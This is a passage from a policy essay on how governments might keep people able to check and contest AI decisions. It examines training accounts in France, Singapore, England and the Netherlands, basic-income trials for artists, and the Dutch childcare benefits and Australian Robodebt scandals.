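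A former benefits clerk might use a voucher for a course in housing law and then help twenty neighbours appeal against wrong decisions. If the clerk did this unpaid, their recorded earnings would not rise, and might even fall because of the hours spent studying. Someone else might earn more because a counsellor helped them find a better employer, even though they had not learned to detect errors.

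The Seattle-Denver results are weaker evidence against vouchers for oversight skills than they first appear, because participants had to choose courses with some connection to their job prospects and nobody tested whether they could do anything new afterwards. But the vouchers probably didn't produce much expertise that went unmeasured, since they bought only half an academic quarter of extra schooling, or about five or six weeks of classes. That might be enough to refresh an experienced clerk's knowledge but not to train a new auditor.

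A trial to answer this question would offer some people cash, some a voucher and some both, then ask everyone to check the same set of decisions without AI. It would need to repeat the test several years later and include people who never used their voucher. Leaving them out would count only the most motivated voucher holders and make the voucher look better than it was.

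## What learning accounts have bought in France and Singapore

France has about 37 million private-sector training accounts, whereas the Seattle-Denver experiment offered vouchers to a few thousand American families. French account holders can spend the money from a phone without asking an employer or an official. Their purchases are good evidence of what people choose when a government reserves money for training and otherwise leaves them alone. Singapore combines a smaller account with schemes that pay for study time or for training inside a firm, which helps to show what an account alone does not provide.

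### How the French account fills up

When the Compte personnel de formation (CPF) opened in 2015, it held training hours instead of money. According to FEETS-FO's *CPF : de lois de finances en décrets, quels sont vos droits aujourd’hui ?* (2026), a trade union's guide to the rules, private-sector workers earned 24 hours a year until they had 120, then 12 a year up to 150. They had to choose courses from official lists and go through their employer or an industry training fund.

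France's private-sector learning accounts have held euros since 2019. An employee or self-employed person who works at least half time gets €500 a year, up to €5,000. People with few qualifications or a disability get €800 a year, up to €8,000. Jobseekers can spend what they built up while working. Civil servants still collect training hours and need their employer's consent to use them.

Workers do not earn these sums by paying contributions, as Capus (2026) points out in *Rapport d'information sur la régulation du compte personnel de formation*, a report for the French Senate's finance committee. A levy on employers funds the accounts, and a waiter gets at least as much each year as an engineer.

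Account holders can buy three kinds of training. The first leads to a full occupational certificate, such as a degree or a vocational diploma. The second leads to a supplementary certificate in a skill such as English, spreadsheets or driving a forklift. The third covers services that lead to neither certificate but that parliament has made eligible, such as driving lessons and skills assessments, in which a counsellor helps someone review their skills and plan a career. A public agency called France compétences keeps the registers of certificates and provides most of the money.

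The 2019 reform converted each saved hour into €15, which bought much more training for some learners than for others. In 2021, an hour's training cost an average of about €7 for a full certificate and €40 for a supplementary one, according to figures in France compétences' *Le compte personnel de formation* (2025). Someone with 150 saved hours received €2,250, enough for about 320 hours of training towards a full certificate but only 56 hours towards a supplementary one.

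### The boom after the app

In November 2019 the French government launched an app, Mon Compte Formation, where people could see their balance, compare courses and buy one. Before the reform, people started roughly 500,000 courses a year. Within two years of the app's launch, that number had quadrupled.

| Year | Courses, after cancellations | Money committed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (from late November 2019) | 1.04 million | €1.29 billion |
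| 2021 | 2.10 million | €2.85 billion |
| 2022 | 1.81 million | €2.60 billion |
| 2023 | 1.34 million | €2.09 billion |
| 2024 | 1.39 million | €2.22 billion |

These are France compétences' figures. For 2025 Capus reports 1.34 million courses before cancellations, compared with 1.49 million on the same basis in 2024.

The reform therefore removed paperwork that had kept many people from getting training they wanted, or at least something they wanted from the list. But even after the boom, only about 3 percent of holders use their account in a given year, down from 5.2 percent in 2021.

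The scheme is affordable only because so few people use it. The average private-sector account held €2,414 at the end of 2025, according to Caisse des Dépôts, the public financial institution that runs the app. Capus puts the total at €89.4 billion, and nobody has set that money aside. If each age group keeps using its accounts at its 2025 rate, people will spend about €22.6 billion of that total by 2075. The government would have trouble paying if it persuaded everyone to use their account to prepare for AI.

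### Fraud

Training accounts attract fraud because holders aren't spending their own money and whoever pays doesn't see the course. Capus describes three common methods. Some holders and training companies claimed public money for imaginary courses and shared it. Thieves stole people's identities and spent their balances. Other companies delivered something real that didn't qualify for public funding or was worth far less than its price, such as an online language module bought cheaply and resold with almost no teaching. One advertisement in the Paris metro invited people to use their training accounts to pay for a holiday in the form of a language trip abroad.

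Estimates of annual losses to fraud range from €43 million to €250 million. The low figure counts only suspicious cases reported to Tracfin, the financial intelligence service, in 2021. The high figure is roughly the fall in spending between 2022 and 2023, after the government tightened the rules. Capus warns that fraud can't explain all of that fall.

The government required a secure digital identity from October 2022, and parliament banned cold calls and messages to account holders that December. Training companies also had to obtain a quality certificate. Between early 2022 and the end of 2025, the number of companies on the app fell from 20,373 to 14,113. In an average year, the Caisse des Dépôts accepts about 30 percent of the companies that apply to join.

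These controls work better against fake courses than against weak ones. The quality certificate covers how a company organises its work, such as how it informs customers and handles complaints, but doesn't show that its students learn much. Since 2025 the authorities have also audited the training itself at a sample of 1,000 companies a year.

Account holders and companies colluded more after identity checks made theft harder. This is the most revealing of the three methods because it shows that some people preferred part of the money in cash to all of it in training. The fee was not what had stopped them from learning, so making a course free did not make them want it.

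### What people study

Capus lists the courses that people bought most often in 2025. These were the top seven.

| Course | Number bought | Average price | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving licence | 299,777 | €1,106 | €60.50 |
| Skills assessment | 92,257 | €2,069 | €104.50 |
| Help with turning work experience into a qualification | 36,299 | €1,693 | €84.70 |
| Lorry licence | 30,071 | €2,222 | €33.10 |
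| Professional English (English 360) | 26,455 | €2,497 | €65.20 |
| Authorisation to drive goods vehicles | 25,684 | €1,153 | €17.40 |
| English test (TOEIC) | 24,186 | €2,212 | €47.90 |

Car driving lessons made up more than a fifth of all purchases. Forklift certificates and Excel courses ranked a little lower, and no AI course made the top twenty.

A driving licence can be a sensible purchase because it widens the range of jobs a person can reach, and on Sen's view of capability it may do more for someone's life than a diploma. But people in densely populated areas, where public transport is usually better, used their accounts for driving lessons at ten times the rate of people in rural areas. Many of them gave personal reasons, and some would presumably have paid for the lessons themselves.

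Ranking courses by number understates how much occupational training the account funds. Learner drivers all train for the same licence, whereas people training for an occupation are spread across thousands of certificates, so few of these appear near the top. Full certificates also take much longer, averaging 256 hours of training in 2024, compared with 38 for supplementary certificates and 24 for services that lead to neither.

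Full certificates made up only 16 percent of the courses people bought in 2024 but about 62 percent of the training hours. They were also the cheapest per hour, at about €10 compared with €44 for supplementary certificates and €57 for the rest, so they accounted for roughly a quarter of the spending. These are hours bought, including some that students who dropped out didn't attend.

More than 250 hours of training is enough to learn a good deal of a trade. The average balance in a French account would just about cover a full certificate, which cost an average of €2,445 in 2024. The account can therefore pay for serious study, although most users choose shorter courses.

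The subjects people chose are less encouraging for anyone hoping to preserve the ability to check AI systems. In 2025, 12,357 people bought the beautician's certificate, compared with 5,962 for all courses in the category that covers accounting and 4,696 for health courses. The certificate may be an excellent choice for learners, since beauticians have good reason to think that software won't replace them soon, but it doesn't add to the supply of people who can audit a company's books.

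### Who uses the account

The account has reached people whom adult training often misses. Half the users are women, and only about a fifth are managers or professionals. According to Capus, 58 percent have no qualification above the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving qualification. Only 16 percent have a master's degree or a doctorate.

Jobseekers made up about 41 percent of users in 2025, up from a third the year before. In 2024, the courses they chose averaged 92 hours, compared with 53 for people in work. About 60 percent of users are between 26 and 45, and about 10 percent are 56 or older.

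These proportions suit contestation better than oversight. A jobseeker without a degree is more likely than a senior radiologist to have neighbours who depend on housing benefit, and could learn to read their benefit letters. Few of the account's users are specialists with decades of skill to lose, so it does little to keep such specialists in practice. They may not need it, since employers already train their most qualified staff more than others.

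Paid study time may matter more than fees for people in work. In a survey by the labour ministry and France compétences, 26 percent of employees who had finished a course in November 2021 said they had studied during working hours. Unemployed people are better supported, because they received some kind of income, usually unemployment benefit, during about 71 percent of the courses they took in 2024. For employees who want to change occupation, a separate French scheme combines the account with continued pay during a long course. Only 14,545 people used their accounts through this scheme in 2025, about one for every 92 courses bought.

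### What users report afterwards

In the summer of 2022, eight or nine months after their courses should have ended, people in the same survey had obtained 57 percent of the certificates they had studied for. The main reason they lacked the rest was that 36 percent had never taken the exam. Very few had failed it.

Completion depended heavily on the subject. Capus cites budget ministry figures showing that 91 percent of people on safety courses succeeded, compared with 39 percent on language and office-software courses. People who legally need a safety certificate to do a job have a stronger reason to turn up for the exam than people who want to improve their English. Voluntary courses in checking AI decisions would probably resemble the language courses more, unless employers or regulators required the certificate.

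Of the users who had jobs when they enrolled, 26 percent were still employees and had changed jobs, been promoted or made some other career move. Of those who had been looking for work, 35 percent had found it. More than half of all users said they had achieved at least one of their aims.

None of this shows what the account achieved, because there was no comparison group and many jobseekers find work within nine months anyway. When asked more directly, 27 percent of surveyed jobseekers said the course had helped them find a job. Among employees, 43 percent said it had affected how they worked, and 30 percent thought they performed better, though nobody tested this. About a fifth of users had no career goal in mind.

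Capus concludes that the account helps careers most when the course is long and leads to a certificate, or when the learner has guidance or a contribution from an employer. This is plausible, but people who choose a long course and persuade an employer to help pay for it are probably more determined from the start.

### The rules in late 2026

French governments have narrowed what people may buy with their learning accounts over the past few years. Account holders responded quickly when the rules on motorcycle licences changed. The lic
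ence became eligible in January 2024, and people committed €130 million to it within four months. In May the government restricted funding for all car and motorcycle lessons to people who had neither licence, and demand for motorcycle lessons collapsed.

That same month the government introduced a co-payment of €100 per course. Jobseekers and people whose employer contributed were exempt. Labour ministry figures quoted by FEETS-FO show that people started 30 percent more courses between January and May 2024 than a year earlier, partly to avoid the co-payment, and 14 percent fewer from June to December.

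The government intended the co-payment to discourage frivolous purchases, but it may also have discouraged people who needed training. The share of users with no more than a baccalaureate fell from 62 percent in 2023 to 58 percent in 2025. Capus suspects that the co-payment caused the drop but considers the link unproven.

The co-payment has been €150 since 2 April 2026, according to the government guide, Service Public's *CPF* (2026). Service Public's *What changes in 2026 for the use of CPF?* (2026) explains that new spending limits took effect on 26 February. By late 2026, the main rules were as follows:

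| Purchase | Limit |
|---|---|
| Full occupational certificate | The balance in the account |
| Most supplementary certificates | €1,500 |
| Skills assessment | €1,600, and only one every five years |
| Car or motorcycle licence | €900, and only for jobseekers or people with at least €100 from an employer or other funder |

The limits favour longer courses, which should help to preserve expertise. But the single limit for all supplementary certificates also reduces funding for some demanding courses. Capus gives the example of data analyst training, which takes 126 hours and costs €8,100 on average. A learner with a full account of €5,000 used to have to pay the remaining €3,100 and now has to pay €6,600. Data analysis is one of the few subjects on the register that could help someone test an automated system across thousands of cases.

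A law of 25 June 2026 made two further changes. Holders must now take the exam at the end of a course that leads to one, or repay the money, and the authorities will start publishing pass rates. Many people never took the exam before, so the requirement should raise the number of certificates. The law also gives companies a reason to prepare students for the exam, though whether students learn more depends on what the exams test.

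The other change makes skills harder to maintain, because holders may no longer use the French account to repeat a course they have already passed, except in languages. The rule is a reasonable defence against fraud and waste, but it means that an accountant who learned to audit by hand ten years ago, and has since left it to software, cannot use the account to retake the course.

LCP's *Budget* describes a government plan for 2027 to steer holders towards sectors that are short of workers or that the government considers a priority. According to 24matins' *CPF : pourquoi certaines formations coûteront bien plus cher bientôt* (2026), the co-payment could rise to €350 for other courses, while AI training would receive more money from other funders. The CFDT, one of France's largest unions, asks who will decide that one person's career plan deserves funding and another's doesn't.

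The plan is not yet law. The National Assembly rejected the whole budget on 4 November 2026, and the Senate then took up the government's original version (Boursorama, *L'Assemblée rejette sèchement le budget de l'État, le texte envoyé au Sénat*, 2026). If parliament adopts the changes, they will apply retroactively from 1 October.

A list of priorities could in principle include checking automated decisions, though a list based only on labour shortages would probably leave it out.

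Since 2025, French employers have been able to add money to an employee's account on condition that it goes towards certain courses, set a deadline for using it, and reclaim what the employee doesn't spend. A hospital could top up its radiologists' accounts for a certificate in reading scans unaided, if France compétences had registered one. Employers' top-ups mostly pay for full certificates, unlike the money people spend on their own. But top-ups remain rare. In 2025 about 17,000 people received them, and half of those people got €350 or less.

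### Singapore's separate schemes

Singapore's SkillsFuture Credit is much smaller than the French account, though the two are often presented together as models for other countries. Several of Singapore's best-known training policies are separate from the credit.

| Scheme | Who receives the money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsFuture Credit, since 2016 | Citizens aged 25 and over | An initial S$500 for approved courses |
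| Mid-career top-up, since 2024 | Citizens aged 40 and over | S$4,000 for a narrower list of courses linked to employment |
| Training allowance, since 2025 | Citizens aged 40 and over on selected full-time courses | Half of recent average income, up to S$3,000 a month for at most 24 months |
| Place-and-train programmes | Employers who hire and train people for a new occupation | Part of the recruit's wages and training |

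Singapore's original credit was a single payment of S$500, whereas a French worker gets €500 every year. That pays for a short course, which was unlikely to make anyone an expert. The top-up is large enough for a longer course, especially since Singapore also subsidises many course fees directly.

The allowance replaces part of the learner's income, which is the biggest gap in the French account. Over 24 months it could come to S$72,000, eighteen times the mid-career top-up, which suggests how much more it costs to pay for an adult's time than for their fees. But the allowance requires full-time study, so a specialist who studied one day a week to stay in practice wouldn't qualify. In 2025 the government announced a much smaller payment of S$300 a month for part-time learners on selected courses, to begin in 2026.

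Recruits on place-and-train programmes already have a job in which to use what the course teaches, whereas people using the credit or the allowance have to find one. But employers join only if they have work for the recruit, so these programmes can't keep people practising a task that employers have automated.

### Britain and the Netherlands

England's training accounts attracted fraud before France's did. England opened its Individual Learning Accounts in September 2000 and let almost any company register as a provider. People opened about 2.6 million accounts, far more than the government had planned for, and some companies claimed money for people who had never studied with them. Ministers closed the scheme in November 2001. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, later estimated that fraud and abuse cost about £97 million.

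The Dutch scheme, the STAP budget, ran from March 2022 until the end of 2023. It offered adults up to €1,000 a year for a course, but they had to apply in rounds, and the money could run out within hours. This favoured people who could apply as soon as a round opened. Critics complained of courses that looked like hobbies and of companies that offered gifts to attract students. The government ended the scheme partly because of such misuse and partly to save money.

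The English and Dutch schemes both made it easy for companies to sell subsidised courses before the government could judge their quality. France made the same mistake, but kept its account and spent years tightening the rules. Paying employers instead of individuals does not remove the risk of fraud. In 2017 a criminal syndicate in Singapore used a group of companies to obtain nearly S$40 million in training subsidies meant for employers.

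Scheme closures are particularly harmful to skills that need upkeep. Someone who took one good course through the English accounts kept the benefit for a while after the scheme closed in 2001, but anyone who relied on yearly funding to stay in practice would have lost that funding with little warning.

### Courses in using AI and courses in checking it

Neither Capus nor France compétences separates courses that teach people to find errors from courses that teach them to produce something, and the two often overlap. For example, students in a full accounting course learn to recognize a wrong figure as they learn to prepare accounts. So the long occupational courses probably build more checking skill than their titles suggest, and a course can help people catch AI's mistakes without mentioning AI.

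Short AI courses may do much less. Employers want staff who can get more done with the software, so training companies will find it easiest to sell courses that teach this. A benefits clerk on such a course might learn to summarise a claimant's file in two minutes. To learn to check such summaries, the clerk would need to read the file first, decide the claim, and then compare that decision with a summary in which the teacher had hidden a mistake. This takes longer and requires a teacher who knows benefit rules as well as software.

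A course can also teach people about AI's errors without teaching them to catch those errors. The clerk may finish the course knowing that language models invent facts and still accept an invented one because it looks right. The physicians whom a language model misled had all taken 20 hours of AI-literacy training, and a supplementary certificate in France takes less than 40 hours on average.

A course's exam is the easiest way to tell what the course is for. If candidates may use an AI system throughout and examiners mark only the finished product, a pass shows that they can use the system. Passing a test of finding errors without AI would be better evidence that they can oversee AI systems and contest their outputs. France now requires learners who use its accounts to take the exam, and it controls which certificates the accounts can fund, so it could require such a test before giving AI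 courses extra funding.

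## Whether people keep up skills that no longer raise their pay

Most people who bought courses in France or used vouchers in Seattle could hope to earn more afterwards. The same is true of nearly every programme researchers have studied, because the programmes ran in economies where skill raised pay. If AI changes that, the results may be a poor guide to how many people would keep learning.

### The same course with a smaller reward

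A hypothetical course in checking benefit decisions costs 6,000 and raises lifetime pay by 4,000, so a completion payment must exceed 2,000 to make the course financially worth taking. If AI cuts the pay gain to 1,000, the payment must exceed 5,000.

An account that covers only fees can stop giving people a financial reason to learn, however much money it holds. Suppose the 6,000 consists of 4,500 in fees and 1,500 in time. An account holding 3,000 used to leave the learner 1,000 better off, but would now leave them 2,000 worse off. Even if the account paid all the fees, the learner would give up time worth 1,500 to gain 1,000.

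Someone who receives unconditional cash will take the course only if they value the learning itself at more than 5,000, whereas 2,000 used to be enough.

The larger payment is also harder to justify. If each new checker saves the neighbours 5,000, the course's value to society has fallen from 9,000 to 6,000, which only just covers its cost. If pay has fallen because the software now makes fewer mistakes, the neighbours save less too, and the government should let the skill disappear. Paying more makes sense only where the benefit to other people has fallen less than the wage.

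### When kibbutzim paid everyone the same

Israel's kibbutzim, which are communal settlements, offer a rare test of how much pay matters to learning. Until 1998 all members received equal wages, and those who worked outside put their earnings into the common pool. *Investment in Schooling Responds to Changes in Returns*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares this to a 100 percent tax on higher earnings. Some kibbutzim then began to base pay on market wages. *Supplement to “How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling”* (Abramitzky and Lavy, 2014) lists wages by education for one of them. Before the reform, every working member there received 8,661 shekels a month. Afterward, members with no more than a high-school education averaged 7,980 shekels and those with a master's degree averaged 10,060.

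Kibbutzim reformed in different years, so the two economists could compare pupils in early and late reformers. In a 2011 working paper, they found that the reforms raised high-school completion by 3.3 percentage points, mainly among children of less educated parents. In the published version, they also found that pupils in early-reforming kibbutzim got more post-secondary schooling in the long run, and that the effect came mostly from kibbutzim that changed their pay the most.

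This is good causal evidence that people learn more when learning raises their pay. But a change of 3.3 points means that pay made no difference to whether most pupils finished school. Kibbutz children could leave as adults and earn more elsewhere, so education always had some financial value to them. People also have many reasons to finish high school, while a radiologist has few reasons to keep reading scans without pay.

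### Ireland's income for artists

The best evidence that cash can keep people practising poorly paid skills comes from artists. From August 2022 to February 2026, Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week. The government chose them at random from more than 8,200 eligible applicants, along with a comparison group of about 1,000 who got €650 a year for completing surveys (Feldkircher and O'Donnell 2024, *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*). Applicants had to show that they were already active in the arts, for example through earnings, exhibitions or membership of a professional body, but recipients didn't have to produce anything. At the start, fewer than a quarter of each group could live on their art alone.

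| Hours per week | Recipients, 2022 | Recipients, 2023 | Comparison group, 2022 | Comparison group, 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making work | 21.3 | 23.9 | 21.6 | 20.4 | +3.8 |
| Research and experimentation | 9.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 8.8 | +2.2 |
| Management and administration | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | +1.1 |
| Training | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | +0.7 |
| Work outside the arts | 8.4 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 10.3 | −2.7 |

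Recipients increased their creative practice by about 5 hours a week while the comparison group cut theirs by about 3, an effect of almost 8 hours. The comparison group's decline is especially relevant to preserving expertise because it suggests that artists without the money were gradually practising less. After two years the gap had reached 11 hours, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts*.

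These figures may be too high. Participants estimated their own hours, and Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge that some may have given answers that would help keep the scheme going. The reported changes also leave about 6 hours a week unaccounted for. Recipients reported almost 8 more hours of art and 1 more of leisure, but fewer than 3 hours less of other work and no clear change in sleep, housework, care, volunteering or exercise. Small cuts in several activities could account for some of the gap, but recipients may also have overestimated how much they practised.

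The groups differed somewhat from the start. Of the applicants drawn for the comparison group, 408 declined to take part, compared with 27 of those drawn for the payment. Feldkircher and O'Donnell therefore compare how each group changed, which removes differences that stay constant over time.

Nobody tested whether recipients became better artists. They did not clearly spend more money on courses or more time mentoring others, and the rules excluded full-time students. The scheme seems to have kept existing artists at work, but there is little sign that it helped them pass on their skills.

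Payments to artists are also an imperfect test of whether people keep up skills that no longer pay, because art can still earn money. King's College London's *What happens when you give artists free money* reports that recipients earned about €500 a month more from art than the comparison group and about €280 less from other work. Some may have used the payment to build a business, which they could not do with an obsolete skill.

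The government has since made the scheme permanent. Under it, 2,000 artists will receive €325 a week for three years, after which a different 2,000 will replace them (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). More than 10,000 people applied, but by early December 2026 the government had selected only 1,247 of the 2,000. *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026) attributes the delay to appeals from applicants whom officials had judged ineligible. The 2027 budget includes €34.4 million for a full year of payments (Casey, 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*). The final evaluation of the pilot has not appeared.

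Someone keeping up a skill in case a machine fails might need support for decades, much longer than the three years that may be enough to write a novel. Judging by the appeals, officials struggle to decide who counts as an artist, and they would probably find it no easier to decide who counts as an expert in checking AI.

### From a vocation to routine checking

A programme in New York State paid 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model* (Noonan and Woronkowicz, 2026) found that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art than unsuccessful applicants and 2.4 fewer on work outside the arts. Their earnings from art did not clearly change, so they are a closer example than the Irish artists of people practising art for its own sake. The study is less reliable than one based on a simple lottery, because the organisers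 gave disadvantaged applicants better odds, and only 23 percent of the comparison group answered the survey, compared with 56 percent of recipients. Noonan and Woronkowicz used statistical weights to correct for both.

They explain the result with a model by the economist David Throsby. He assumes that artists enjoy making art and take other jobs only to cover their living costs, whereas most models of work assume that people dislike it and do it for the money. Suppose an artist has 40 hours a week to work, needs 400 a week, and can earn 5 an hour from art or 15 in a café. The artist has to spend 20 hours in the café, which leaves 20 for art. With an unconditional transfer of 100 a week, the artist needs only 10 hours in the café and can spend 30 on art.

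A former benefits clerk in the artist's place would earn nothing by reading decisions. The clerk would need to work about 27 hours in the café without the payment and 20 with it. The payment would free almost 7 hours, but the clerk may prefer to spend them on something other than benefit letters. The low-income Americans in the OpenResearch study, who also received $1,000 a month, mostly used their freed time for leisure.

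The difference between the two groups probably depends largely on whether people enjoy the work for its own sake. Millions of people still study chess, although computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and a retired radiologist might enjoy studying unusual scans without pay. It is harder to imagine anyone reading 200 correct benefit decisions for pleasure to find the one that is wrong. Unconditional cash would therefore tend to preserve the expertise that people find interesting, even though AI systems may well make their mistakes in the dull cases.

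### Oil wealth and Alaska's dividend

Education seems to suffer when a country's income doesn't depend on its people's skills, as in oil-rich states. In 2001 the economist Thorvaldur Gylfason found that countries with more of their wealth in natural resources had lower secondary-school enrolment and spent a smaller share of national income on education. Pupils in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia score well below the international average in mathematics, although both countries can afford good schools.

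These are only correlations, and other researchers have found the opposite. In 2006 Jean-Philippe Stijns compared 102 countries using different measures of resource wealth and found that mineral wealth went with more education. Norway has a lot of oil and a well-educated population. Oil states also differ from other countries in their politics and in how recently they built their school systems. Their governments may have less reason to invest in citizens whose taxes they don't need. Many people in the Gulf work for the state, which has often rewarded diplomas more than performance. That may explain why people there collect credentials without the skills to match, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a basic income.

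Better causal evidence comes from American coal counties. Dan Black, Terra McKinnish and Seth Sanders found that high-school enrolment fell there when the 1970s boom raised the pay of less educated workers, and rose again in the bust. World energy prices drove the boom, so differences between local schools are unlikely to explain the pattern. Like the kibbutz study, this suggests that some young people respond when education pays less than the alternative. However, those teenagers could leave school for well-paid jobs, which might not exist in a heavily automated economy.

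Alaska has paid all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually one or two thousand dollars. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. The payments had no effect on overall employment but raised the share of people in part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. No pilot can provide this kind of causal evidence about a permanent payment to everyone. It suggests that a small basic income would not draw many experts away from the jobs that keep them in practice.

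There is less evidence on what Alaskans learn. *What do we know about the effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (Guettabi, 2019) lists research on employment, consumption, inequality, health and crime, but not education. Another study, described in the Juneau Empire's *Study: PFD increases spending on kids among low-income families*, found that low- and middle-income parents spent more on school lessons, clothes and electronics. The dividend gives Alaskans a little income without work, but it barely changes the reward for learning, because employers there still pay more for skill.

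### Partial and full automation

How far pay for skill falls depends on how much AI can do without people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares an economy in which some essential tasks still need a person with one in which AI can do all of them.

If some tasks still need people, workers move into those tasks. Human work then limits how much the economy can produce, so it stays well paid and labour keeps a stable share of national income. If checking AI is one of these tasks and employers bear the cost of errors, they will pay for the skill and people will have a reason to learn it. A government would then need to pay mainly for checking that benefits others, such as helping neighbours appeal a decision.

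If AI can do every essential task, the supply of machines such as computers and robots limits output. Labour's share of income approaches zero, and the rest goes to the machines' owners. Work would no longer determine who is rich, though wages might not fall to zero, since even a tiny share of a vast economy could be a decent sum.

Whether a UBI shares out the gains from automation depends on who pays for it. An equal payment leaves the gap between any two incomes unchanged, so in the paper it reduces inequality only if people with high incomes fund it. The gap does shrink relative to average income. A tax on capital works under both partial and full automation, provided the UBI rises with capital income. A tax on the use of AI software works only for a while, because software becomes abundant and earns a shrinking share of income.

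Growiec and colleagues do not model learning, so their results concern how well a UBI protects incomes. A generous UBI in a fully automated economy could give everyone time to study but no financial reason to do so. People might still be useful for checking the machines' work because they are independent of the machines, but a model that counts only output leaves out that value.

Economically sensible policy could even work against preserving expertise. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, also from 2026 and by the same economists, examines the case where AI lowers office workers' pay so far that they consider switching to manual jobs. It finds that the best policy at that point is to tax AI and subsidise manual work, with or without a UBI. The subsidy would give a struggling auditor one more reason to become a plumber. That may be the right outcome for most auditors, but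 the model doesn't account for the value of keeping a few of them able to check the books.

### A small salaried corps

A government could hire the overseers it needs instead of paying millions of people in the hope that some keep up a skill. In a country of 50 million adults, employing 5,000 overseers at 80,000 a year each would cost 400 million a year, or 8 per adult. A basic income of 100 a month would cost 60 billion a year before taxes recovered any of it.

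A salary lets overseers earn money from the skill again and gives them time to practise on cases unaided. Nobody appears to have tried this for AI. The nearest parallel may be in New York, where the organisation that gave artists cash also ran an employment programme. *The Impact of Stable Employment in the Arts* (Figueroa, Aramendi and Westphal, 2025) evaluates that programme, which was meant to help artists through the pandemic and the insecurity of their trade, not to preserve a skill that was no longer in demand.

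One objection is that good experts come from a large pool. Hospitals find their best radiologists among thousands of doctors who have read scans for years. If only a few hundred people ever learn to read scans, the corps will have to take almost anyone who applies. People trained in the same small scheme may also miss the same errors.

The salary would create some of this pool by itself. If a post is worth 60,000 more over a career than the alternative, a one-in-twelve chance of getting it is worth 5,000. That is exactly the shortfall in the invented course, so up to about twelve people per post would have reason to take it. (Fewer would do so if they dislike risk, and people without savings can least afford the gamble.)

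Twelve candidates per post may be enough. If aptitude follows a normal curve and examiners can measure it perfectly, selecting from two candidates per post gives overseers who average 0.8 standard deviations above the typical candidate. The average rises to 1.8 with twelve candidates per post and 2.7 with a hundred, so most of the improvement doesn't require the whole population to take part.

A course may not reveal who is good, and this is the harder problem. If it takes five years of real cases to tell, someone has to pay many people for those five years, and employers who have automated the junior jobs won't. The government could hire more trainees than it means to keep, give them several years of supervised work and retain the best. With three trainees for every permanent post, this would cost far more than the corps alone, but still a small fraction of a basic income. The trainees who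 left would also have learned to check AI systems, and some might help their neighbours with benefit letters.

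## Whether recipients can challenge AI systems and the payer

To get an error in an automated decision corrected, the person who finds it needs time to pursue the case, standing (the legal right to bring it) and enough independence from the decision-maker to risk a dispute. The Dutch and Australian governments kept running harmful automated benefit systems for years after people had identified the problems.

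### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. It used a self-learning model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, to select suspicious ones for officials to check by hand. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) notes that the model's use of nationality was later found to be discriminatory.

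Much of the harm came from how officials responded when they found a mistake. Under the "all or nothing" rule, a family that had received €12,000 and failed to pay €300 of its own share of the childcare bill could have to repay the whole €12,000. If officials suspected gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded 24 equal monthly instalments, in this case €500 each. Parents who couldn't pay could lose their car or their home. Government advisers had recommended a hardship clause in 2004, but the cabinet rejected it because exceptions would slow the system down.

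Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Rank-and-file tax officials also knew about the harm, according to the MP Renske Leijten in DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020). Eva González Pérez, a legal-aid lawyer, started working on the case in 2014. She says in Utrecht University's *Searching for the truth together* that she discovered the problem by chance, and she gives most of the credit for exposing it to two journalists and two MPs, including Leijten, who kept asking questions. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, but the courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

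In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though the scandal may not have caused every removal. The finance ministry also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, paying each €30,000 or more, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). That comes to at least €600 million.

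### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's system used a flawed calculation, not machine learning. From 2015 the government compared the income benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

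Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their A$26,000 in earnings, averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. They would appear to have earned that much while claiming to earn nothing, and would get a bill for benefits they had been fully entitled to.

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the royal commission that investigated the scheme. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, whereas the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to disprove debts going back as long as five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

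Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. In December 2016, volunteers started collecting recipients' stories under the hashtag #NotMyDebt, as The Conversation describes. That same month, the country's main welfare charity body explained the averaging error to the minister. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt. He made the same ruling four more times that year.

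The department corrected the individual debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, and the scheme continued. Ignoring them was easier because first-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, according to The Canberra Times. By 2019 there had been "a couple of hundred" such decisions, Carney told The New Daily (*Government has already lost hundreds of secret robo-debt appeals*, 2019).

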